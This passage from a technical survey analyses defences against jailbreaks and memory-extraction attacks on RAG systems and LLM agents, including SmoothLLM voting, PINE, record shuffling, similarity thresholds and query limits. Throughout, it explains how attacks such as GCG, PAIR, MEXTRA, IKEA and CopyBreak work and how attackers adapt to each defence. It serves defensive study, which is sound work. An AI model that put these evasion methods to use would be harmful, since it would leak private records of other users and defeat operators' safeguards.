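The system then returns a randomly chosen answer from those that agree with the vote. If most of the answers are harmful, the user gets a harmful one, so an operator who wants the system to refuse in that case has to add that behaviour.

Suppose each altered copy defeats the attack with probability α, independently of the others. The probability that the vote comes out safe is then

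P(safe) = Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. A tie counts as safe.

The value of α depends on how fragile the attack is. Robey and colleagues call a string k-unstable if changing k or more of its characters makes it fail (this k is unrelated to retrieval depth). Their attacks on Llama2 averaged 168 characters, including 95 in the gibberish string. Altering 10% of the text changes 16 characters, about nine of them in the string. If five changes are enough to break the string, the attack will fail on nearly every copy.

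### Results and costs in chat models

Without a defence, GCG succeeded on 98% of harmful requests with the open model Vicuna and on about half with Llama2. With random swaps and more than six copies, SmoothLLM reduced both rates to below 1%. Even two copies with 10% of characters swapped reduced the success rate to 14% on Vicuna and 3% on Llama2, because the attack then has to succeed on both copies.

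The noise also makes ordinary answers worse. With only 5% of characters altered in each of 20 copies, Llama2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, dropped by 6.4 percentage points to 70.3%, and Vicuna's dropped by 5.5 points to 71.9%. Instruction-following declined steadily as the share of altered characters rose. Every query also requires N model calls instead of one.

Robey and colleagues tried a variant that answers the original, unaltered query unless every altered copy produces a harmful answer. It restored normal performance on the instruction test, and they report similar protection against attacks. However, the rule as they describe it would also answer the original attack prompt whenever the alterations had defeated the attack in the copies. An operator using this variant would need another check to tell a defeated attack from a legitimate query.

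Heavier noise can also distort the measurements. When the system altered 20% of the characters, the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words and symbols. Some automatic judges count that reply as a successful jailbreak, so the measured success rate rose when there were few copies.

### When a vote helps

The table below is an original calculation, not a finding from any of these papers. It assumes independent copies.

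| Chance that one copy defeats the attack | Majority of 5 defeats it | Majority of 11 defeats it | All 5 defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | Over 0.99 | 0.59 |

For the middle row, the chance that at least three of five copies defeat the attack is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.84

Taking a vote across several altered copies makes the likelier result for a single copy even more likely. Extra copies therefore improve protection when each has a 0.7 chance of stopping the attack, but weaken it when that chance is 0.4. In the second case, an operator would do better to send one altered copy.

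Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, give a general condition for this. For the vote to succeed with probability at least 1 − ε, it is enough that

α ≥ 1/2 + √( ln(1/ε) / 2N )

With 11 copies and ε = 0.05, each copy would have to defeat the attack with probability 0.87. This condition is stricter than necessary, since the exact formula gives 95% protection at about 0.73. Adding copies lowers the required probability towards one half but never below it.

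It is optimistic to assume that the results for different copies are independent, because every copy contains the same attack and goes to the same model. Suppose 70% of an attacker's prompts fail on every copy and the other 30% succeed on every copy. A randomly chosen prompt then fails with probability 0.7, whether the defence uses one copy or takes a majority vote over 5, 11 or 1,000.

Even under independence, a vote of eleven that blocks 92% of prompts gives only modest protection against extraction, because the attacker sends many prompts. Out of 30 prompts like MEXTRA's, about nine would succeed against a single altered copy, five against a vote of five copies and two against a vote of eleven. The attacker can also resend a prompt that failed, since the system adds fresh noise each time. A prompt that gets past a vote of eleven 8% of the time has a better than even chance of succeeding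 at least once in ten attempts.

### Commands in ordinary English

Changing a few characters stops a GCG string from working, but an extraction command in plain English doesn't depend on exact spelling. If a model can interpret "pts" as patients and "bak" as back when a doctor types them, it can probably interpret a misspelt instruction to list earlier queries.

Disabling a plain command may take more changes than the system makes. In that case, α in the formula is close to the rate at which the model ignores the command anyway. Raising q enough to make the command unreadable would also make the legitimate part of the query unreadable.

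PAIR is a jailbreak attack in which one language model writes persuasive requests in fluent English to another. In the original tests, SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5, but only halved it on Vicuna and GPT-4.

Robey and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack. GCG's optimiser can't work directly on SmoothLLM, because random changes to characters give it no gradient to follow. They optimised strings against a stand-in that adds noise to the model's tokens, then tried them on the real defence with ten copies. The new strings worked no better than ordinary ones. This is reassuring about gibberish strings, but an attacker who knew about the defence could switch to fluent English.

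Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested six defences against attacks of that sort. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, mostly role-play, invented personas and hypothetical scenarios, and ran them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. SmoothLLM's character noise increased the attacks' success rate, even though nobody had tuned the prompts to a particular defence.

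Lin, Niu and colleagues suggest that noise might backfire because models are rarely trained on randomly corrupted text, so their response to it is hard to predict. For instance, a misspelt request might fail to trigger a refusal but still be clear enough for the model to answer.

Pratap and colleagues chose jailbreak prompts whose harmful content runs through the whole text, whereas an extraction query usually has a separate command part. Random noise only introduces spelling mistakes into that part and doesn't remove it.

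Some extraction attacks resemble GCG. Hu and colleagues' MARAGE attack, for example, adds an optimised string to a query, and random alterations might well break that string. None of these studies tested random alterations against MARAGE, and an attacker facing such a defence could go back to a handwritten command.

Later versions of the method are designed to do less damage to honest queries. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) keeps the vote but replaces the character noise with changes that preserve meaning, such as translating, summarising or paraphrasing the query. The paper reports a better balance between protection and normal performance than earlier defences, across three models and three attacks. Lin, Niu and colleagues argue that methods of this kind keep the model helpful but often let harmful prompts through, while SmoothLLM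 tends to make the model refuse harmless ones.

Their own method combines the two. It damages each copy at random, then repairs it with a step such as spell-checking or paraphrasing before sending it to the model. They report that it resists both established and adaptive jailbreaks. The repair step may be a drawback against memory extraction, because a spell-checker will restore a damaged command just as well as a damaged question.

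### Adding noise to the records

A defender could add the same noise to the retrieved records instead of the query. This would prevent exact copying, but a person can still read a name with one wrong letter. An attacker who extracted the same record several times, with different noise each time, could compare the versions and recover the original.

Meanwhile, the agent would lose its worked examples. Altering 5% of a 300-character program changes 15 characters, which could easily stop the program from running. The agent's model might repair the code as it reads it, but it might then repair the private text too.

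Noise in the query has a similar cost for agents that need exact details. If the system swaps 5% of characters, an eight-digit patient number has about a one in three chance of losing at least one digit:

1 − 0.95⁸ = 0.34

SmoothLLM's vote doesn't correct such errors, because it checks whether the answers are harmful, and an answer about the wrong patient looks harmless. The system could return that answer even if most of the copies had the right number.

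### Copies that can use tools

A chat model's answers stay inside the system until the vote is over, so one bad answer among five does no harm. An agent may run a program, send a message or search a website while still working on its answer. If all five copies can do this before the vote, an attack that succeeds on just one of them can still do harm.

With each copy defeating the attack 70% of the time, and again assuming independence, the chance of at least one leak is

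1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83

The vote would protect a chat model 84% of the time, but if five copies could act freely, at least one would leak 83% of the time. That is nearly three times the 30% risk from a single altered copy. To keep the risk below 5% with five active copies, each copy would have to defeat the attack about 99% of the time.

The vote therefore has to come before any action. EHRAgent writes its whole solution as a program before running it, so an operator could collect five programs, compare them and execute one. This is harder with RAP, the shopping agent, because each click depends on the page the previous click opened. The system would need a vote at every step, or an isolated copy of the website for each version of the agent. Even a search isn't safe to run before the vote, since an agent can leak a stored query by typing it into an outside site's search box.

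Someone also has to decide what the copies are voting on. SmoothLLM's judge detects harmful answers, whereas a memory defence would need one that detects another user's record in a program or a click. An operator who had such a judge and trusted it could run the agent once on the unaltered query and have the judge inspect the proposed action. That would be an output-side defence and would need only a fraction of the computation.

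If the agent searches its memory separately with each of the five altered copies of the query, it may retrieve more records in total than it would with the original. Searching once with the original query avoids this. The agent should also store at most one record at the end of the task, or the memory will fill up with misspelt duplicates.

### Changing the order of the records

Retrieval systems often re-rank the documents they find, using a second model to score each one against the query and then sorting them by score. In the same series of experiments that tested summarising, Zeng and colleagues tested whether re-ranking protects a RAG store. They put the most relevant document closest to the query, hoping that the model would concentrate on it and repeat less of the others.

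Re-ranking had almost no effect on either targeted or untargeted attacks. The tested system retrieved two documents per query, so there were only two possible orders, and re-ranking might have had more effect on a longer list. But whatever the list's length, if h only changes the order, h(E(q, M)) contains exactly the same records as E(q, M), and the attacker can still ask for all of them. Dropping some of the records is a different defence. MEXTRA's successful prompts usually extracted every retrieved query, and reordering could not have reduced that.

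Order can matter when the model repeats only some of the records. Let pᵢ be the probability that the model leaks whatever record is in position i, and suppose this depends only on the position. The expected number of leaked records is

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ

which is the same for every order. A random shuffle gives each record the average of these probabilities, so it spreads the risk more evenly without reducing it.

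Suppose four positions have leak probabilities of 0.9, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8. An attacker can expect to get 2.4 records per query, whatever order the records are in. Shuffling gives each record a 0.6 chance of leaking, which lowers the risk for a record that was always first and raises it for one that was always third.

Shuffling may also help an attacker who repeats a query. Suppose the model always responds the same way to the same prompt and never outputs the record in third position. Without shuffling, repeating the query would not leak that record. If the system shuffles the records each time, the record soon lands in a more exposed position. With a 0.6 chance of a leak on each attempt, three attempts would leak it with probability 1 − 0.4³ = 0.94. This would matter for attacks like MEXTRA, whose prompts kept retrieving the same records. An operator who knew which positions leaked least could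 put the most sensitive records there, but the other records would be less protected.

### Where models copy from most

*Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how position affects extraction from a RAG store of 1,165 Wikipedia articles. The attacker used 230 questions from an older dataset, each with a command to copy the surrounding text.

In one experiment, the attacker's query was placed in each of the 15 gaps between 16 retrieved passages. Mistral-7B copied the most when the query was near either end of the prompt and the least when it was in the middle. In a separate comparison, the model copied text more easily when it came after the query than when it came before. Putting the query last, as in LLM(C || E(q, M) || q), is therefore a little safer than putting it first.

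An operator could go further and place the user's query in the middle of the records. Qi and colleagues used this arrangement only to study its effect, and they note that current RAG systems don't use it. This placement would probably make the model worse at following honest queries too.

The order of text inside a record may also affect copying. Qi and colleagues found that the attack recovered more when the store was split at the ends of sentences than when it was split at a fixed length. They suggest that models copy coherent text more readily. Shuffling the sentences inside each record might therefore reduce exact copying. However, the private facts would still be there, and shuffling the lines of a stored program would make it useless as an example.

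### Making the model less sensitive to order

The same study tried to remove the effect of position altogether, using a method called PINE. In most language models, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, and the model also tracks each token's position. PINE lets a chosen group of text pieces draw on one another in both directions. It then arranges them by how strongly they relate to each other, so their original order no longer matters.

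Qi and colleagues put the retrieved documents and the user's query in one group, separate from the system prompt. They hoped this would stop the model from giving special weight to the last instruction it reads, which is normally the attacker's. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B, with overlap measured by ROUGE-L on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Defence | Overlap with the retrieved text | Reconstruction rate |
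|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3 | 88.9% |
| System prompt forbidding repetition | 91.1 | 87.6% |
| PINE | 71.3 | 58.0% |
| PINE and the system prompt | 67.3 | 52.3% |

PINE reduced the reconstruction rate by about a third, and by about two fifths when combined with the system prompt. The effect was much larger than that of re-ranking, but more than half of the text still leaked. Qi and colleagues didn't design an attack against PINE, so a determined attacker might recover more.

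The reconstruction rate is defined as the length of the recovered passages divided by the length of the original text in the store. The store held about 1.57 million words, so a rate of 89% would mean that each of the 230 queries recovered about 6,000 new words on average. The rate more likely describes the share of the retrieved text that leaked.

The evaluation also did not measure how well the system still answered ordinary questions, which makes the result hard to interpret. An honest query is an instruction too, and PINE gave it no more weight than the surrounding documents. The model may have leaked less because it had become worse at following any instruction.

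*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024) introduced PINE and tested whether it improves performance at answering questions from documents, comparing two responses, generating molecules with given properties and solving maths problems. In each task, PINE treats interchangeable items equally, such as the documents or the conditions of a problem. Here the items treated equally include the user's query, so good results on those tasks would not show how much this use might reduce performance.

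PINE also works inside the model, so it is a borderline input-side defence. The operator needs access to the model's internal calculations to use it. EHRAgent and RAP both ran on GPT-4o through a commercial service, so their operators couldn't have used PINE.

### Why instructions don't remove the effect

A much easier defence would be to tell the model to ignore the order of its inputs. Zhang, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Ranked by Position*, tested this instruction on models that rank films and products for a user. Each model received a list of 25 items, and the attacker could change only their order. The attacker tried up to 50 orders to get a chosen item into the top five, although the user had shown no interest in it.

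On film recommendations, reordering moved 12% of such items into the top five. The researchers then added five instructions, including a plain order to ignore the list's sequence, a persona immune to position and a set of numbered rules. The attack's success rate stayed between 12% and 13%. They conclude that the bias comes from how the model processes text, so changing the prompt's wording can't remove it.

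Changes to the model worked better. The table shows the main alternatives for film recommendations. Ranking quality is scored from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant items come first.

| Defence | Items pushed into the top five | Ranking quality | Cost per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0% | 0.829 | 1× |
| Training on shuffled lists | 11.7% | 0.849 | 1× |
| Training that penalises different scores for different orders | 0.7% | 0.777 | 1× |
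| A model built to ignore order | 0% | 0.784 | 1× |
| Averaging the scores over 20 orders | About 0% (inferred) | 0.848 | 20× |

Simply training on shuffled lists barely weakened the attack, although it improved the rankings a little. Averaging over many orders looks attractive apart from the extra computation, but Zhang, Cheng and Chen inferred that it would protect the model and did not rerun the attack to check. Among models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, larger ones were not consistently safer.

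The attacker in this study targeted rankings and controlled the order directly, whereas someone attacking an agent's memory can influence the order only through the wording of a query. The study is still useful to operators who hope that a sentence in the system prompt will make the order irrelevant. Averaging is also not easy to apply to agents. A system can average 20 scores for a film but not 20 programs, so an agent would need to take a vote across outputs and would have the same problems with tools as SmoothLLM.

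### What shuffling does to answers

Shuffling may offer little protection, but it seems to reduce accuracy only slightly in RAG systems. *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of arranging the top five passages. Two were designed to exploit the model's positional bias. One put the most relevant passages in the positions the model attends to most, and the other kept misleading passages out of those positions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three sets of factual questions.

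| Model | Search order | Reversed | Random | Relevant passages favoured | Misleading passages avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.5 | 71.3 | 71.0 | 71.7 | 70.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.8 | 68.0 | 66.7 | 67.3 | 66.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 69.6 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.3 | 74.4 | 74.6 | 74.3 | 75.5 |

None of the arrangements differed significantly from a random shuffle. In controlled tests with one relevant passage and several harmless ones, moving the relevant passage did change accuracy by up to five percentage points. In realistic searches, however, the top results usually contain misleading passages as well as relevant ones. With embedding-based search methods, over 60% of questions had at least one highly misleading passage in the top ten. Putting the top results in the best positions therefore favours misleading passages as well as relevant ones.

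*Inference Scaling for Bridging Retrieval and Augmented Generation* (2024) gives order more importance. It found that earlier passages contributed more to the answer, larger models had the same bias, and correcting for it improved answers. It also gives a reason not to trust search order too much. On one set of web questions, a method that ranked the relevant passages higher than the search engine did produced slightly worse answers, with ROUGE-L falling from 37.8 to 36.8.

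Cuconasu and colleagues tested only short factual questions, which call for one fact from one passage. An agent that imitates worked examples may depend on order in other ways, for example by following the last example most closely. This can be tested by running the agent's usual tasks with its records in several random orders. Each shuffle should move whole records, so that every query stays with its own solution.

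### When rank carries information about trust

The order of search results is sometimes evidence of which ones are trustworthy. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) studies RAG systems that answer from web searches, where an attacker may have planted false text or hidden instructions in some pages. Search engines have spent two decades fighting manipulation, so an attacker can usually plant a page near the bottom of the results more easily than at the top. A defence that treats the results as an unordered set loses this information.

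Their method asks the model to answer the question from each document separately. Another model checks which answers contradict each other, and the system keeps the largest group of documents whose answers are all consistent. If two groups are the same size, it prefers the one with higher-ranked documents. Suppose documents 1, 2 and 3 agree, and so do 1, 2 and 5, but 3 and 5 conflict. The system keeps 1, 2 and 3. Without the ranks, it would have no basis for choosing between the two groups.

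On one set of questions about current events, GPT-4o-mini with this defence answered 76% correctly when there was no attack. Its accuracy was still 76% when the attacker corrupted the last of the ten documents, and 70% when the attacker corrupted the first. Without the defence, its accuracy was 77% with no attack, 64% with the last document corrupted and 49% with the first corrupted.

For larger searches, Shen and colleagues use random sampling that favours higher-ranked documents. The system draws two documents from the top 50, repeats this 20 times, and compares the 20 resulting answers. Each document is 10% less likely to be drawn than the one ranked above it. Over the 40 draws, the first document should appear about four times, while the last has only about a 2% chance of appearing. A uniform shuffle before sampling would give a planted page at the bottom the same chance as the best source.

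Order affects an undefended system in a less predictable way. A corrupted document in tenth place reduced Mistral-7B's accuracy on the same questions from 64% to 12%, while one in first place reduced it to 49%. Shen and colleagues think this model gives more weight to text near the end of the list. Shuffling would move the corrupted document out of tenth place 90% of the time, so it could help in this case, but it would make a corrupted document that started in first place more dangerous.

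An operator can shuffle documents without losing their ranks by storing each rank separately, using the ranks to select documents, and shuffling the selected documents just before the model reads them.

An agent's memory usually ranks records only by how closely their old queries resemble the new one. An attacker can therefore get a poisoned record near the top by making it closely resemble the queries it should affect. Since rank provides little information about which records to trust, shuffling the list loses little of that information. If the memory also records who wrote each item, or whether an earlier solution worked, the operator can use that as better evidence of trustworthiness than rank.

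## Truncating queries and limiting retrieval

Shuffling leaves every retrieved record in the prompt. An operator can instead reduce the amount of text that reaches the prompt by shortening queries, fetching fewer records or limiting how often each user can send queries. Most of these controls are simple settings that need no extra model and add no noticeable delay.

| Control | Effect on an extraction query |
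|---|---|
| Length cap | Removes whichever part comes after the cut |
| Removing irrelevant passages | Mostly removes the command part |
| Smaller retrieval depth (k) | Leaves both parts alone, but the information part brings in fewer records |
| Similarity threshold | Makes the information part fail unless the whole query resembles a record |
| Limit on queries per user | Leaves both parts alone, but the attacker can send fewer queries |

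### Capping the length of a query

A length cap cuts off a query after a fixed number of characters or tokens, or rejects any query over that limit. Zeng and colleagues put the command at the end of their extraction queries, so truncation would remove it first. But an attacker who noticed this could put the command at the beginning.

The cap would also have to be very low. Zeng and colleagues limited the information part of their untargeted queries to 15 tokens, and their most effective command had five words. The doctor's question about warfarin patients who came back within 30 days is ten words long, so a cap low enough to block the attack would also block many ordinary queries.

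A looser cap could help the attacker. In tests on medical dialogues, an eleven-word command retrieved 266 different dialogues and led the model to copy 48 passages, while the five-word command retrieved 332 and led it to copy 110. A cap that made an attacker switch from the longer command to the shorter one would therefore have more than doubled the number of copied passages. Copying fell to 20 passages or fewer only when the command had at most two words.

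Some attacks need longer queries. In a targeted attack on graph RAG with medical data, Liu and colleagues leaked 69% of the retrieved entities with a 21-word command, but under 2% with an eight-word command. The longer command worked because it asked for full descriptions, which an attacker could probably request in fewer words. A cap on query length would also hinder continuation attacks on long documents, because these attacks test for membership by submitting half a document.

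For an agent that searches by edit distance, the length of a query affects which records it can reach. Turning one text into another takes at least as many changes as the difference in their lengths:

edit distance(q, qᵢ) ≥ |length(q) − length(qᵢ)|

Short queries therefore tend to retrieve short records. Wang and colleagues exploited this in a version of MEXTRA that varied prompt length from 30 to 230 characters on EHRAgent and from 50 to 180 on RAP. When RAP used edit distance, 50 of these prompts retrieved 79 different records, compared with 58 for the basic prompts. Capping query length would presumably undo part of that gain, but it would also make long records harder for honest users to find.

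Truncation is risky for honest users because it can remove what they are asking for. A doctor might paste in a long case history and put the question at the end. Rejecting the query and asking for a shorter one is safer than silently answering only part of it.

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), a benchmark of lasting attacks on agent memory, includes a cap that cuts each new memory entry to 80 characters. This leaves less room for planted instructions, but 80 characters can still hold private information. In the invented record about warfarin, the cap would keep Elsie Hart's name and age and remove only the reason she was in hospital. The cap would also remove most of a stored program.

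### Removing irrelevant passages

A system can remove the parts of a query that seem irrelevant to the task, as a tool called the Minimiser does, instead of cutting the query at a fixed point. A request to list earlier queries is irrelevant to counting readmissions, so this method mainly removes the command part of such a query. MEXTRA's aligner makes the command harder to remove by presenting it as part of the agent's normal work.

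If the trimming succeeds, the search receives a cleaner query and may retrieve a wider range of records, as it did when Yao and colleagues tested query rewriting. Trimming would remove the command, but it would not weaken an attack that consists of ordinary questions.

Truncating a query can remove context that the agent needs. For example, the instruction "Leave out Elsie Hart" could look irrelevant in a question about warfarin, but removing it changes the answer. Long requests contain more of these exceptions and background details, and the user may not notice that the agent ignored one.

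### Why n queries reveal at most n × k records

Retrieval depth sets a firm limit on extraction. If an agent searches its memory once per query and fetches k records, the model can repeat at most k stored queries in reply. Over n queries,

records extracted ≤ different records retrieved ≤ n × k

The total also can't exceed m, the number of records in memory. With 30 attack queries, the ceiling is 120 records at k = 4, 90 at k = 3 and 30 at k = 1. MEXTRA extracted 50 queries from EHRAgent at k = 4, so reducing k to 1 would have prevented at least 20 of those leaks. MEXTRA extracted 26 queries from RAP at k = 3, which is already below the ceiling of 30 at k = 1, so reducing k to 1 wouldn't guarantee fewer leaks.

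The ceiling depends on the number of different queries. Wang and colleagues ran each prompt up to three times, but repeating a prompt retrieves the same records unless the memory changes. An agent that searches several times during one task has a higher ceiling, because each search can bring in another k records.

The limit k covers only retrieved records. In one example from Wang and colleagues, EHRAgent listed seven questions although k was 4. The other three were fixed examples in its system prompt. An operator who takes such examples from real users' queries exposes those queries to everyone, whatever the value of k.

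Real attacks stay well below the ceiling because different queries retrieve some of the same records. Even random searches would overlap. If every search drew k records at random from a memory of m, the expected number of different records after n searches would be

m × (1 − (1 − k/m)ⁿ)

For EHRAgent, with 200 records, this gives 200 × (1 − 0.98³⁰) ≈ 91, and for RAP it gives about 73. MEXTRA's prompts retrieved only 55 records from EHRAgent and 27 from RAP. Chance therefore explains part of the overlap, and the rest comes from the prompts being too similar. Nearly half of the records MEXTRA retrieved came up more than once.

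### What happens when k is smaller

Wang and colleagues varied k from 1 to 5 on both agents and found that a larger k consistently led to more extracted queries. On RAP, the number of queries extracted fell clearly behind the number retrieved once k reached 4, because outputting the whole set became harder for the model.

Results from RAG document stores are less consistent. Zeng and colleagues attacked a store of company emails at three retrieval depths, with 250 queries per test.

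| Model and measure | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7b-Chat, personal details (targeted) | 140 | 107 | 110 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, personal details (targeted) | 200 | 224 | 147 |
| Llama-7b-Chat, close copies of emails (untargeted) | 79 | 114 | 127 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, close copies of emails (untargeted) | 121 | 213 | 240 |

Retrieving one email instead of four roughly halved the number of close copies from GPT-3.5-turbo, but both models then revealed more personal details. Zeng and colleagues suggest that these models handled long contexts poorly and copied only parts of one document, whereas a single email was easier to repeat. GPT-4o usually repeated everything MEXTRA retrieved, so more capable models probably leak more as the number of retrieved items (k) grows.

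A targeted attack can still succeed when k is small, because the attacker needs only the best match. Liu and colleagues varied the number of entities and relationships retrieved in graph RAG from 5 to 15. The smallest share of entities and relationships leaked at 5, but the attack still obtained 86 pieces of targeted information.

A smaller k gives the agent fewer worked examples. With only one, it may copy an unsuitable method instead of picking the closest of four. Wang and colleagues didn't measure how k affected the agents' ordinary work. In the deployment-time study, chat agents that retrieved fewer sessions recalled less about their users, though recall is a different task from imitating a program. An operator could run the agent's usual tasks at each k and choose the lowest value at which it still performs well.

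### Memory size and the way of measuring similarity

The number of records in memory and the scoring function also affect how much leaks. Wang and colleagues tested both agents with edit distance and with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings and equals 1 when they match. The table shows the number of stored queries extracted by 30 prompts at each memory size. The cosine results use MiniLM, RAP's usual embedding model.

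| Agent and scoring function | 50 records | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, edit distance | 31 | 43 | 50 | 51 | 58 | 59 |
| EHRAgent, cosine similarity | 14 | 20 | 20 | 23 | 27 | 24 |
| RAP, edit distance | 23 | 36 | 46 | 56 | 64 | 63 |
| RAP, cosine similarity | 18 | 24 | 26 | 30 | 31 | 34 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that a larger memory carries a higher risk. Larger memories leaked more records in total, but a smaller share of their contents. EHRAgent with edit distance leaked 62% of a memory of 50 records and 12% of a memory of 500. Deleting old records protects the people in them, but makes each remaining record more likely to leak.

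Switching EHRAgent from edit distance to cosine similarity reduced the number of extracted queries from 50 to 20 at the standard memory size. This looks like an easy defence to add, but the experiment didn't check whether the agent still found useful examples. It also works mainly against attackers who don't know about it. When RAP used cosine similarity, adding topical phrases to the prompts increased the number of different records retrieved by 50 prompts from 35 to 84, slightly more than the 79 reached by the best edit-distance attack. However, the phrases weakened the command, so the attack extracted noticeably fewer queries than it retrieved.

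The embedding model made little consistent difference. The answering model mattered more on RAP, where MEXTRA extracted 26 queries with GPT-4o, 23 with GPT-4 and 17 with Llama3-70b. Llama3-70b leaked less mainly because it often failed to produce usable output. It completed only 8% of the shopping tasks, compared with around 40% for the other two.

### Similarity thresholds

With a fixed k, the search always returns k records, even if none of them is much like the query. A similarity threshold τ removes the poor matches:

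E(q, M) = {(qᵢ, sᵢ) : f(q, qᵢ) is in the top k and f(q, qᵢ) ≥ τ}

Some systems set a maximum distance instead of a minimum similarity, so a lower number is stricter. The right value also depends on the embedding model, so operators can't copy it from another system.

Zeng and colleagues tested maximum retrieval distances on RAG stores. In the table, the untargeted columns count passages the model copied word for word. The targeted columns count passages about chosen diseases and personal details from emails. Answer quality is the ROUGE-L score on the medical store, which was 0.100 without retrieval.

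| Maximum distance | Medical, untargeted | Medical, targeted | Medical, answer quality | Emails, untargeted | Emails, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 121 | 122 | 0.391 | 82 | 116 |
| 1.0 | 113 | 118 | 0.363 | 75 | 95 |
| 0.8 | 63 | 127 | 0.361 | 47 | 85 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 112 | 0.370 | 7 | 33 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 73 | 0.358 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.274 | 0 | 0 |

At a distance of 0.6, untargeted leakage from the medical store nearly disappeared while targeted leakage hardly changed. The random web text in an untargeted query resembles nothing in the store, whereas a query that names a disease is close to the dialogues about it. Tightening the limit to 0.4 reduced targeted leakage by 40% and cost honest users about 11% of the benefit of retrieval:

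(0.391 − 0.358) / (0.391 − 0.100) = 0.11

This is a much better trade-off than summarising achieved on the same measure, but the test favoured the threshold because its legitimate queries were patients' messages from the same collection as the stored dialogues, which made close matches unusually likely.

Other honest questions may be much further away. *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) describes how to choose a limit by measuring these distances. GPT-4o wrote 100 highly relevant questions for each of ten medical dialogues, and the average distance between a question and its dialogue was 0.857. If the two studies' distances are comparable, a limit of 0.4 would block most of these questions. The study used a limit of 0.8 to avoid blocking relevant documents, but that is below the measured average, so it must have blocked many of them.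 For real systems, it more sensibly recommends a limit slightly above the average, such as the largest distance observed. An agent's operator could make the same measurement with past queries and the records that proved useful for them.

Liu and colleagues found a similar trade-off in graph RAG when they tested a cosine similarity threshold on 100 medical questions. Raising the threshold reduced both targeted and untargeted extraction but made the answers worse. At 0.8, the search returned almost nothing for most queries, so the system was effectively a language model without its store.

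### Why natural questions pass

*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* raised the cosine threshold step by step against six attacks on RAG stores. Thresholds up to 0 had no effect because nearly all matches scored higher. A threshold of 0.3 clearly reduced retrieval for the four attacks whose queries were random or built from optimised tokens. At 0.5 and 0.7, retrieval fell close to zero for nearly every attack, but recall, the share of relevant documents the search still finds, also dropped sharply between 0.3 and 0.7.

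The two attacks that got past the similarity threshold of 0.3 write text that resembles the store's contents. IKEA asks natural questions about the store's subject, and CopyBreak writes passages that could plausibly come before or after something it has already extracted. On the medical store, their matches scored around 0.4, compared with about 0.2 for two of the attacks that optimise tokens, so a threshold of 0.3 separates those groups. But no threshold can separate IKEA's questions from honest ones with the same score, because similarity doesn't measure the sender's intent.

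The next table comes from the same benchmark and averages over four stores. It shows distinct records retrieved as a percentage of all records retrieved, including repeats.

| Attack | No threshold | With a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 20.3 | 11.2 |
| Random sentences | 11.7 | 6.0 |
| Tokens optimised towards random targets | 56.9 | 28.7 |
| DGEA (tokens optimised away from earlier results) | 60.9 | 24.0 |
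| CopyBreak | 26.5 | 22.4 |
| IKEA | 24.5 | 31.3 |

IKEA's score rose with the threshold on, but IKEA may not have reached more of the store. The defence also shrinks the score's denominator, which is the total number of retrieved records, just as it shrinks the denominator of MEXTRA's efficiency score.

Attackers can partly offset the threshold by making each new query differ from the previous ones, which raised DGEA's score under the threshold from 24.0 to 30.4. The effect of a threshold also varied with the language and embedding model. On Chinese medical dialogues, it reduced DGEA's score from 51 to 29 but left the random-token attack's score almost unchanged, at about 15.

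Wang and colleagues didn't test a similarity threshold against MEXTRA. It would probably work quite well against the basic prompts on an agent that compares embeddings, because those prompts ask about earlier examples and mention no patient, drug or product. Prompts with topical phrases should be closer to the stored queries, and an attacker can lengthen the phrase until the prompt passes the threshold.

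Among honest users, limiting retrieval mainly hurts those with unusual tasks. When a doctor asks the first question about a new drug, the agent may retrieve no examples, even though an old program for a different drug would have helped. The operator can reduce this problem by supplying a few invented examples whenever the search returns nothing. EHRAgent already has three fixed examples in its system prompt.

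### Limiting queries per user

Limiting queries reduces n in the n × k ceiling. If each user may send 20 queries a day, one account can reach at most 80 records a day when k is 4, or 20 when k is 1. An attacker with m accounts has a ceiling of m × n × k, so the limit gives little protection if opening an account is easy.

A limit on the number of queries would have to be low to be effective. Wang and colleagues increased the number of MEXTRA prompts from 10 to 50 and saw no significant slowdown in extraction. With 50 prompts, agents that used edit distance leaked more than 30% of their memory, and agents that used cosine similarity leaked more than 10%. In a targeted attack on graph RAG, Liu and colleagues obtained about 5% of a medical graph's entities with 50 queries and over 27% with 250.

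Attacks reach fewer new items as they go on. *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026) ran attacks of 2,500 queries on RAG stores that hold images as well as text. Each run reached between 273 and 356 new items in its first 500 queries, but only 50 to 131 in its last 500. The study presents this as support for query limits, but those limits may need to be lower than 500, since a limit of 500 would still allow the most productive part of the attack.

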